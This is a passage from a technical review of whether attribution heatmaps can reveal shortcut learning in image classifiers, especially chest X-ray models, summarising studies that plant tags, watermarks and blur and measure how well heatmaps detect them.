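A network that can predict race when trained to do so might ignore it when diagnosing disease. Banerjee and colleagues found that a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays encoded race, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They didn't test whether the network used race. Gichoya and colleagues say that models appear to use race to produce different results for different groups, but they base this on earlier reports and acknowledge that their own study did not establish any new differences.

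*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) looked for a connection between how well a network's features predict a sensitive attribute and how much its errors differ between groups. The researchers measured both in 3,456 networks that they trained on one collection of chest X-rays, varying the task, the attribute, the training method and its settings. For diseases, they compared false-negative rates, the share of sick patients that the network misses. For the label "no finding", they compared how often the network wrongly declared sick patients healthy.

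These differences, called fairness gaps, were as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. They tended to be larger in networks that encoded the attribute more strongly. The correlation was 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. The study concludes that the networks use demographic shortcuts.

The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because training settings could affect both the encoding and the errors, and a disease may be harder to see in one group than in another. Changing the training gives stronger evidence. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was about 20 percentage points. Some methods closed this gap with little change in the overall AUC, including one that discourages the network from encoding age. This is consistent with age being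 a shortcut the network doesn't need, although another successful method worked by giving more weight to the group with the worst results.

The improvement often didn't carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks with smaller gaps on the original collection tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. On average, the networks that encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps at other hospitals than those with the smallest original gaps. This adds some evidence that the encoding matters, but it is still indirect.

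The researchers got this evidence without heatmaps, by comparing error rates and internal features, and they needed a record of each patient's age, sex and race. Yang and colleagues found that radiologists can barely recognise race on a chest X-ray, so even a heatmap that highlighted exactly the right pixels might not have helped a radiologist discover the race shortcut. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that most heatmap analyses assume a person can see the shortcut.

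### A colour shortcut that heatmaps did reveal

Anders and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample to the rule that heatmaps can explain only spatial shortcuts. They made ten versions of a standard collection of handwritten digits, one for each digit. In each, they coloured about 20% of that digit's images and left all other images white on black. The colour was on the digit itself, so the shortcut and the task evidence occupied the same pixels, as in the hair example.

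They trained a small network on each version, computed LRP heatmaps for the partly coloured digit and used SpRAy to sort the heatmaps into two groups. To find out which networks had learned the shortcut, they coloured every image in the validation set, whatever digit it showed. Accuracy on ordinary images was 98% to 99%, and a network that ignored colour would have scored the same on the coloured ones.

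For six of the ten digits, the heatmaps of coloured and white images separated clearly. For five of these digits, the network had learned the shortcut, since its accuracy on coloured images was below 30%. For the sixth, 1, accuracy stayed above 50%, so a clear separation didn't always mean a strong effect. For 2 and 4, the network seemed to have learned little or nothing about the colour, and the maps accordingly didn't separate. For 8, SpRAy missed the shortcut.

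Anders and colleagues could make this separation because they deliberately kept the scores for red, green and blue at each pixel separate, whereas an ordinary heatmap combines them into one number. Suppose a pixel's scores are 1, 1 and 1 in a white digit and 0, 0 and 3 in a blue one. These are easy to tell apart, but both add up to 3, so no method of sorting could distinguish the two maps from the sums alone. The same applies to the model that compares red with blue. Its map is flat if the software keeps only the largest absolute value at each pixel, but the separate signed scores are positive for red and negative for blue, whereas a brightness detector's scores are the same for all three colours.

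So a map can separate two properties that occupy the same place if it has another dimension in which they differ. That dimension was colour for the digits and fineness of detail for the defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues studied. In both cases, the researchers had to choose a suitable dimension before they could see the shortcut.

SpRAy also needed the four fifths of the images that had no colour, for comparison. Even if a heatmap of one blue digit kept all three colours separate and showed that the blue values mattered, those values would also matter to a network that recognised only the digit's shape.

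X-rays are grey, so separate scores for red, green and blue would add nothing, and nobody has found another dimension that isolates race. Anyone can see that a group of digits is blue, but even if SpRAy did sort a disease classifier's heatmaps by race, a radiologist looking through the groups would probably not notice that the patients in each shared a race unless somebody had recorded it.

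## Does a heatmap on the right region mean that the model will generalise?

Developers also use heatmaps to argue that a model has no shortcut. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), for example, applies seven attribution methods to a chest X-ray classifier and concludes that its predictions rely on relevant anatomy instead of dataset-specific confounders. Developers who argue this way assume that a model whose heatmaps highlight the right region will also work on images from other sources. Viviano and colleagues started from the same assumption. To test it, they trained networks to ignore everything outside a chosen region, then checked whether the networks with better-placed heatmaps did better on shifted test sets.

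### Five ways to make a network ignore the background

The chosen region of an image is called its mask. The researchers hid the rest by shuffling the pixels outside the mask into a new order each time they fed the image to the network. This destroyed any shapes there without changing the overall brightness or adding a fixed pattern that the network could learn.

The simplest method, masked training, uses only these shuffled images for training and complete images for testing. ActDiff, the researchers' own method, also shows the network the complete image, and penalises it if the two versions produce different internal features. If $o(x)$ is the list of features for the complete image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled version, training minimises

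$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde{x}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty. A network that responds to a text tag in the corner computes different features once the tag is shuffled away, which increases the second penalty. The adversarial method has the same aim. It trains a second network to detect from the features whether the image was shuffled, and rewards the classifier when that network is wrong.

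GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") act directly on the heatmap by penalising input gradients outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, while RRR uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities.

To measure how well each heatmap matched the mask, the researchers kept only the heatmap's brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computed the IoU ("intersection over union"), which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a share $s$ of these pixels lies inside the mask, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, so an IoU of 0.40 means that 57% of them lie inside, and an IoU of 0.02 means 4%. Randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.33 with a mask that covers half the image but only 0.05 with one that covers a tenth, so IoUs aren't comparable between datasets whose masks differ in size.

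### Crosses, hearts and pneumonia

The first dataset consisted of artificial images containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. In the 500 training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right corner when there were two. The test images reversed this. An ordinary network learned the position of the box, and its test AUC was 0. Masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial method all produced networks that could count crosses. GradMask and RRR trained unstably and did less well, but still stopped the network from relying on the box.

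On these images, better heatmap placement and higher AUC generally went together. Networks from masked training were an exception, generalising even though their heatmaps still highlighted the box. Their training images never contained an intact box, so they could not learn which corner went with which answer.

The second dataset combined X-rays from two public collections, PadChest and NIH, and the task was to detect an enlarged heart. PadChest supplied 90% of the sick patients in training and 10% in testing. The mask was a circle that cut off the edges of the image, because the researchers had noticed that the two collections' images differed in areas far from the lungs. In the third dataset, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the direction of the X-ray beam. One direction accounted for 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other for 90% in testing. The masks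 were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The table shows averages over ten networks per method. "Gradient" and "integrated" are the IoUs for input gradients and integrated gradients.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: gradient | Heart: integrated | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: gradient | Pneumonia: integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
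| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

When the researchers removed the association between confounder and disease from the data, ordinary networks reached an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. The shortcuts therefore seriously harmed performance, and an AUC of 0.20 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

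For enlarged hearts, masked training gave the best AUC, but its input gradients overlapped slightly less with the circle than those of ordinary networks. Its integrated gradients overlapped more, so this case alone isn't decisive. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and heatmap placement.

The pneumonia results fit less well with the assumption that a heatmap on the right region means the model will generalise. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the IoU for integrated gradients fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask produced the best-placed input gradients, but its networks did no better than guessing. On both X-ray datasets, networks trained with masking generalised better than ordinary networks, even though their averaged heatmaps highlighted the shoulders even more.

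### What could explain the mismatch?

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that the confounder may lie inside the mask. Scanner settings and the direction of the beam affect that part of the image too. This would explain how a network can have well-placed heatmaps and still fail. It would not justify assuming that a network with well-placed heatmaps will generalise, and an auditor who approved one on that basis would be wrong.

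*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a possible example. Of two classifiers for collapsed lung, the one that did better on CheXpert did worse on X-rays from another collection. In 15 of 18 cases that this classifier confidently and correctly identified in the second collection, Grad-CAM highlighted the upper right lung. The study suggests that the classifier had learned where collapsed lungs tend to be in CheXpert instead of what they look like. Eighteen heatmaps are thin evidence, but few auditors would object to the highlighted region.

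ActDiff's pneumonia networks did well even though their heatmaps were badly placed, and a confounder inside the mask can't explain that. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A network could also use the background for a good reason, such as correcting for exposure, as in the suppressor example.

Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. For enlarged hearts, masked training raised the AUC by an average of 0.07, which is less than the AUC's standard deviation of 0.09 across the ten networks. But ActDiff's gain of 0.48 for pneumonia is about ten times its standard deviation. An unreliable attribution method probably doesn't explain that result either, because input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion all gave ActDiff a lower IoU than ordinary training, although the three methods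 could share a weakness.

Heatmap placement may still carry some information about shortcuts, even though improving it doesn't reliably improve generalisation. In the study, ordinary networks trained without the association had better-placed heatmaps than those trained with it, on both X-ray datasets and with all three attribution methods. For input gradients, the IoU was 0.48 instead of 0.40 for enlarged hearts, and 0.17 instead of 0.10 for pneumonia. The test images also had a different mix of hospitals or beam directions, which may explain some of the difference. The study's overall comparison of AUC and IoU covers only networks trained with an association, so it doesn't capture this difference.

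The training methods also need data that most developers lack. Viviano and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using validation images in which the association was reversed. When they gave the validation images the same association as the training images and set $\lambda$ to 1, ActDiff's pneumonia networks had an AUC of 0.83 on the validation images and 0.33 on the reversed test images. A developer with reversed images could use them to detect the shortcut directly.

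### A misplaced heatmap may be the method's fault

A heatmap that highlights the wrong region doesn't show whether the model relies on that region or the attribution method has misrepresented the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and compared the models' Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings in CheXpert. The brightest point of the map lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

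The two networks were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837 on NIH images, so the transformer's lower hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that it relied on worse regions. Chapagai and colleagues also scored how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, the Grad-CAM scores had rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.22 with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed much better with each other (0.51 to 0.62). Grad-CAM is therefore probably at least part of the reason for the transformer's lower hit rate.

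A well-placed heatmap can also mislead, because many diseases usually appear in the same place from one image to the next. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heatmaps into boxes and compared each with boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box passed a lenient overlap test every time. Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping, clearly beat the best of these alternative boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings in the NIH collection. Radiologists tested the same way on CheXpert images beat the alternative boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings, depending on how the boxes were drawn and compared, so the test can be passed.

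Qiu also made a map that didn't depend on the disease classifier. It scored how unusual each patch of an X-ray was compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays, using a network trained without disease labels. Averaged over eight findings, its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the radiologists' boxes in 50% of cases, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. A map that contains no information about the classifier can therefore match a radiologist's box about as well as the standard methods do.

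### Hiding the region that should matter

Sourget et al. tested directly which regions a classifier needs. They made four further versions of a collection of 93,203 X-rays from PadChest. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and the other two hid everything else. They trained networks on each version to recognise five conditions, including pleural effusion.

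When the training and test images had the same parts hidden, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle hidden. For pneumonia, networks trained without the rectangle still reached at least 0.74. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs hidden found only two of 35 cases of disease, so the networks evidently used something that the resident couldn't. One of the two cases the resident found was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden.

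Networks trained on complete X-rays had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were hidden and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. These results don't prove that the networks used a shortcut, because real signs of effusion may lie just outside the lung outline. The rectangle around the lungs includes this area, and the AUC was 0.91 when the whole rectangle was visible. The result for networks that never saw the rectangle is stronger evidence of a shortcut because those networks couldn't use this area.

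Training on the right region alone didn't solve the problem. On complete NIH X-rays, networks trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion, compared with 0.67 for those trained on only the rectangle, 0.63 for those trained on images without the lungs and 0.53 for those trained on only the lungs. Part of the loss may come from the change between training and testing, since complete X-rays include shoulders and markers that are absent from lung-only images.

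A second task, detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, shows how a network can use the wrong property of the right region. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. SHAP highlighted the disc, as it should. But when Sourget et al. took a network trained on images of the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, its AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. It had learned to associate a larger disc with glaucoma. A network trained on complete photographs may not do the same, but a heatmap that highlights the disc can't rule it out.

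### Does placement predict success at another hospital?

Some studies have found that heatmap placement and model performance improve together. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models that match X-rays with text descriptions. The models' AUCs explained 92% of the variation in how often the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the disease. But the models differed widely in ability. On NIH images, the brightest point lay on the disease 7% of the time for the general-purpose network CLIP and 62% of the time for the best model trained on X-rays. A model that can't recognise a disease is unlikely to locate it, so we can infer little from this correlation about two models that score equally well when one of them uses a shortcut.

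Training experiments are more relevant. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, rewarded networks for keeping their heatmaps inside boxes drawn around objects. In one experiment, every land bird in the training photographs appeared on land and every water bird on water, while the test photographs mixed birds and backgrounds. Boxes for a small number of images were enough to improve test results. The background is a spatial shortcut, like the box in Viviano and colleagues' artificial images, so a mask can exclude it.

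*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports a similar benefit on chest X-rays. A model trained with the location of each sign of disease was better at locating disease, and performed better at other hospitals, than one trained only with a label for each image. However, the locations also give the model more information about the disease, which could improve both abilities without one causing the other.

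Chapagai and colleagues ran a much larger test on individual predictions. They applied their two networks to X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. For each heatmap, they divided the chest's share of the total score by its share of the image. A value of 1 means the heatmap is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere.

When the convolutional network reported a disease, the median value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the report was right or wrong. The table shows how well this value and the network's confidence separated correct reports from false alarms, measured by AUC.

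| Site | Heatmap on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were informative only in Hanoi, and much of that information came from differences between diseases. Within a single disease, the median AUC there was 0.53. The measure is also coarse, because a heatmap on the wrong lung scores as well as one on the correct lung, so a finer measure might do better.

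The researchers then combined the heatmap value with measures of confidence to predict errors, using NIH data to set the weights. At equal confidence, NIH reports with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong. The opposite was true in Hanoi, so adding the heatmap value lowered the error predictor's AUC there by 0.023. Confidence alone was more useful. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, the same heatmap selection raised the share of false alarms from 63.6% to 64.8%.

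## How reliably do heatmaps find a shortcut that researchers have planted?

A heatmap may highlight an irrelevant part of an image because the model relies on it or because the attribution method is wrong, and with ordinary images it is hard to tell which. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial feature, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class, train a model and check that its predictions depend on the feature. They then know what a correct heatmap should highlight and can measure how closely the actual heatmaps match. A fair test also needs models that ignore the feature. Otherwise, a method that highlights every tag would score well even though it can't show whether a model uses the tag.

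### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

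To find out whether a model relied on a feature, the researchers took images without it that the model had not assigned to the marked class $j$. They added the feature and counted how many of these images the model now assigned to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the feature} \,\big|\, \text{does not predict } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

The researchers counted a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. They trained five models of each kind and made heatmaps with four methods. They compared the heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

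| Measure | First heatmap | Second heatmap | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant model, image with the feature | Ideal map that highlights only the feature | High |
| Cause for concern | Reliant model, image without the feature | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Reliant model, image with the feature | Normal model, same image | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure models the situation of an auditor who doesn't know about the feature and has only images without it. If both models produce the same map, the auditor can't use it to detect the problem. A high false-alarm score means that a normal model's heatmap could make it look as if it relies on the feature. The last column of this table for tagged hand X-rays shows how the normal model's map compares with the ideal map.

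| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal model against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a tag that the model used, but the worst on the other measures. One would expect this from a method that traces sharp edges regardless of what the model has learned.

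The first and last columns compare heatmaps with the same ideal map, so the difference between them indicates how much a heatmap depends on whether the model uses the tag. For the input gradient, the difference is only 0.09. On dog photographs it is negative, since the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of reliant models (0.71). SSIM is also higher when two maps are dark in the same places, so these scores don't prove that the tag was bright in the normal models' maps. But given these scores, an auditor has little reason to treat a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut.

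The blurred background, which is spatial but easy to overlook, was a harder test. The longer version of the study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), reports known-signal scores for blur between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and datasets. Even an auditor who suspected blur would therefore have found little evidence of it in the heatmaps.

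This result is less certain than it looks, because another table in the appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the study doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ideal map may also be too strict a standard. It highlights the whole background, but a network could detect blur from a few places where edges are normally sharp. A heatmap that highlighted only those places would be correct but still score poorly.

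### Can a heatmap warn of an unknown shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps don't reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The guided backpropagation scores support this. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 on tagged datasets, meaning that the maps of reliant and normal models looked fairly similar. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so these methods' maps did differ between reliant and normal models.

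However, a difference between two maps doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses a shortcut. Two normal models trained from different random starting points may also have only weakly similar maps, and the study's tables don't report how similar such maps are. An auditor also usually has only one model and no normal one to compare it with. And if the image contains no tag, no highlighted region will look like a tag. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but the argument for it depends less on these scores than on what people can see in a heatmap, which the researchers tested in a separate user study.

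Oddly, the false-alarm scores were mostly higher than the cause-for-concern scores. For the input gradient on hand X-rays, the false-alarm score was 0.51 and the cause-for-concern score was 0.37, so models that relied on the tag and normal models had more similar maps when the tag was present than when it was absent. This may be because both models' maps highlight the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, questioned the measures themselves. They computed them for made-up heatmaps of pure random noise, which contain no information about any model. The noise got a known-signal score of 0.965, almost as good as the 1.000 of an ideal method, and a cause-for-concern score of 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report an SSIM of almost zero for random images. The scale of the maps may explain the contradiction. For two unrelated noise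 images with the same average and the same variance $\sigma^2$, SSIM is roughly

$$\frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a small constant that depends on the range of values the software expects. If the noise is strong compared with this constant, the result is close to 0, and if it is weak, close to 1. An SSIM score of 0.65 therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers scaled the maps.

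Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. They trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models on images of simple artificial shapes. The planted feature was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. They made heatmaps with integrated gradients and trained a separate network to tell from a heatmap which kind of model it came from. They then tested this network on heatmaps from models it had not seen. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that it found nothing useful in the heatmaps.

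On one collection of flat shapes, the accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.90 for images that belonged to the marked class but did not contain the feature. On a collection of three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 0.99, and it stayed near 1.0 even for images from other classes, in which the researchers could see no obvious sign of the shortcut. The result also held when the shortcut was noise, which isn't confined to one region of the image. So a heatmap can contain information about a shortcut that is absent from the image, even if people can't read that information.

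This method doesn't give auditors a way to find an unknown shortcut. The second network learned from 70 models that relied on the feature and 70 that didn't, so whoever trained it had to know about the feature already. The images were also much simpler than X-rays.

### Leaving the model no alternative

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The designers of one early benchmark always gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, and assumed that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same images and found that it could recognise the classes from either the background or the animal alone. A heatmap that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right.

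They solved this by randomly relabelling photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then planted an artefact, such as a watermark, in every photograph with the new positive label. A network that doesn't use the artefact will be right half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than one in $10^{43}$, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the artefact.

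The five artefacts were a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels and a watermark. Each could change only a certain region $F$ of the image. If $s_i$ is the heatmap's score at pixel $i$, the share of the total score inside that region is

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

The share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the planted region should be close to 100%, since the rest of the image contains no information about the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95% accuracy, and computed this share for five heatmap methods. No method was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Random scores would have averaged about 40%.

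The 31% outside the region is a clear error, but a viewer may still have noticed the artefact, because on these averages a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside. The results also depended heavily on the artefact. A watermark was often easier to detect when it was present than when its absence led to a negative prediction. An auditor who looks only at heatmaps of healthy patients could therefore miss a tag that marks the sick ones.

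Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of each artefact in five steps, for instance by changing the size of the watermark's letters from 7 to 15 pixels. Only SHAP on watermarks got consistently better at revealing the artefact as it became more visible. That improvement is of limited use, because people can find a large watermark by looking at the photographs and need heatmaps most for artefacts that are hard to see.

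The researchers also tested whether heatmaps reflect how strongly a model depends on the artefact. If they keep 70% of the original labels instead of assigning all of them at random, the bird alone allows an accuracy of up to 70%, and the artefact alone allows 100%. Guessing gives 50%, so the artefact adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes after the bird. Shapley values average these two gains, which gives at least 40 points. That is 80% of the total gain of 50, so the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit. If the researchers keep a proportion $r$ of the labels, the minimum share for a perfect classifier is $1.5 - r$.

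For watermarks, SHAP followed this pattern, but the input gradient did so only on images that contained a watermark. For other artefacts, even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, did not show the expected decline as $r$ rose. The networks also became more accurate during training by relying more on the artefact, but most heatmaps barely reflected this.

### Tags, lines and missing corners in chest X-rays

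Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays and planted one of three confounders: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted strip that hid the lower part of the image. The confounder appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and never in the negative ones. The test images had the same mix, so relying more on the confounder raised the model's AUC towards 1, and only the heatmaps could reveal the problem.

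Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the confounder's pixels that are among the brightest 10% of the heatmap:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{confounder pixels in the brightest 10\%}}{\text{all confounder pixels}}$$

A good method should score 0 when no training images contain the confounder, and higher as the proportion that contain it rises. The researchers also checked whether adding the confounder to an image changed the heatmap. For both measures, they used only images for which adding the confounder reversed the prediction.

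SHAP did best of the five methods that explain an existing network. It was excellent at finding tags but had trouble with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's segments, since a single segment can easily cover a small tag but not a set of long thin lines. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the confounder, so researchers could not use its score to tell whether the model had learned a shortcut.

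Attri-Net had the best overall results. It is a classifier that first generates a heatmap for each disease and then makes its prediction from the heatmap using a simple weighted sum, so the heatmap highlights what the final step uses. In the researchers' example of bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could understand. A hospital could choose such a model from the start, but Attri-Net can't be used to find out what an existing classifier has learned.

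The way the researchers chose images makes the comparison with 0% contamination hard to interpret. They included an image only if adding the confounder reversed the prediction, so the confounder affected the output in these images even if the model had never seen it in training. A heatmap that highlighted the confounder would correctly show its effect on the model, yet the researchers count any score above zero as an error. Some of the errors attributed to guided backpropagation here may be real, given its results in other tests, but this test alone can't prove that.

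All three confounders were spatial and had clear outlines, so the study supports using SHAP to look for tags and similar objects. It contains no evidence on whether SHAP can reveal confounders such as zoom, colour or the patient's sex.

### A watermark that means nothing

In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that didn't matter. The strongest evidence on these false alarms comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined how much a heatmap depends on what the model has learned about a feature and how much on the feature's appearance.

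Researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so the watermark didn't help identify the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on the confounded version clearly used the shortcut, since their AUC was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Those trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

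The researchers then made heatmaps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the area doesn't stand out. The value was typically about 1 without a watermark, but about 2 with one, whichever version the network had trained on.

The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this value, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. The methods included integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and two kinds of LRP. An edge detector that did not use the network also highlighted the watermark.

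The heatmaps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without watermarks. This is only partly a false alarm, because the watermark lowered those networks' AUC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. The balanced networks are a better test of false alarms, because watermarks hardly affected their accuracy. They may still have used the watermark as a suppressor, to correct for the way it brightened part of the animal, but that would not be a shortcut.

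Another experiment shows how much the methods depend on the pixel values. The researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But the gradient version of SHAP and one kind of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients also did this for confounded and balanced networks.

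Clark and colleagues also planted a non-spatial shortcut by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. The heatmaps had separate scores for hue, lightness and saturation, so in principle they could reveal this shortcut, as separate colour scores had revealed the coloured digits. For most methods, however, the share of importance given to lightness depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

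The exception was deconvolution, a method related to guided backpropagation. In confounded networks, it gave lightness more importance for both darkened and brightened images than for normal ones, and in the other networks it showed no such difference. A reliable method should show this pattern, but the result comes from only one method on one task.

*Feature salience* suggests that famous successes of heatmaps, including the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse photographs, may be partly due to how the features looked. This seems too strong for the horse tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing images, and the tag did not form a separate group in the heatmaps of the neural network that ignored it. In the test by Hinns and Martens, too, the watermark's rank depended on how many of the training images of zebras had one.

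Differences in processing may explain part of the disagreement. Hinns and Martens averaged the signed scores within the watermark before dropping the sign, so random positive and negative scores could cancel out. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs first. Their measure also ignores the overall strength of the map, so a network that barely responds to the watermark can get the same value as one that depends on it.

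### Why do the verdicts differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies score heatmaps. For example, a tag might cover 1% of an image, with all its pixels among the heatmap's brightest 10% and together holding 20% of the total score. Sun and colleagues' measure would give this heatmap a perfect 1, while Zhou and colleagues' would give it 0.2, which looks like a failure. By Clark and colleagues' measure, the tag would be 20 times as important as the average pixel, but this counts as a success only if the value is much lower for a model that ignores the tag.

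The size of the artefact matters for similar reasons. If a confounder covers a quarter of the image, at most 40% of its pixels can be among the brightest 10% of the heatmap, so even a perfect heatmap can't score above 0.4 for confounder sensitivity. On Zhou and colleagues' measure, however, a large region raises the score, because even random attributions put a large share of their total inside it.

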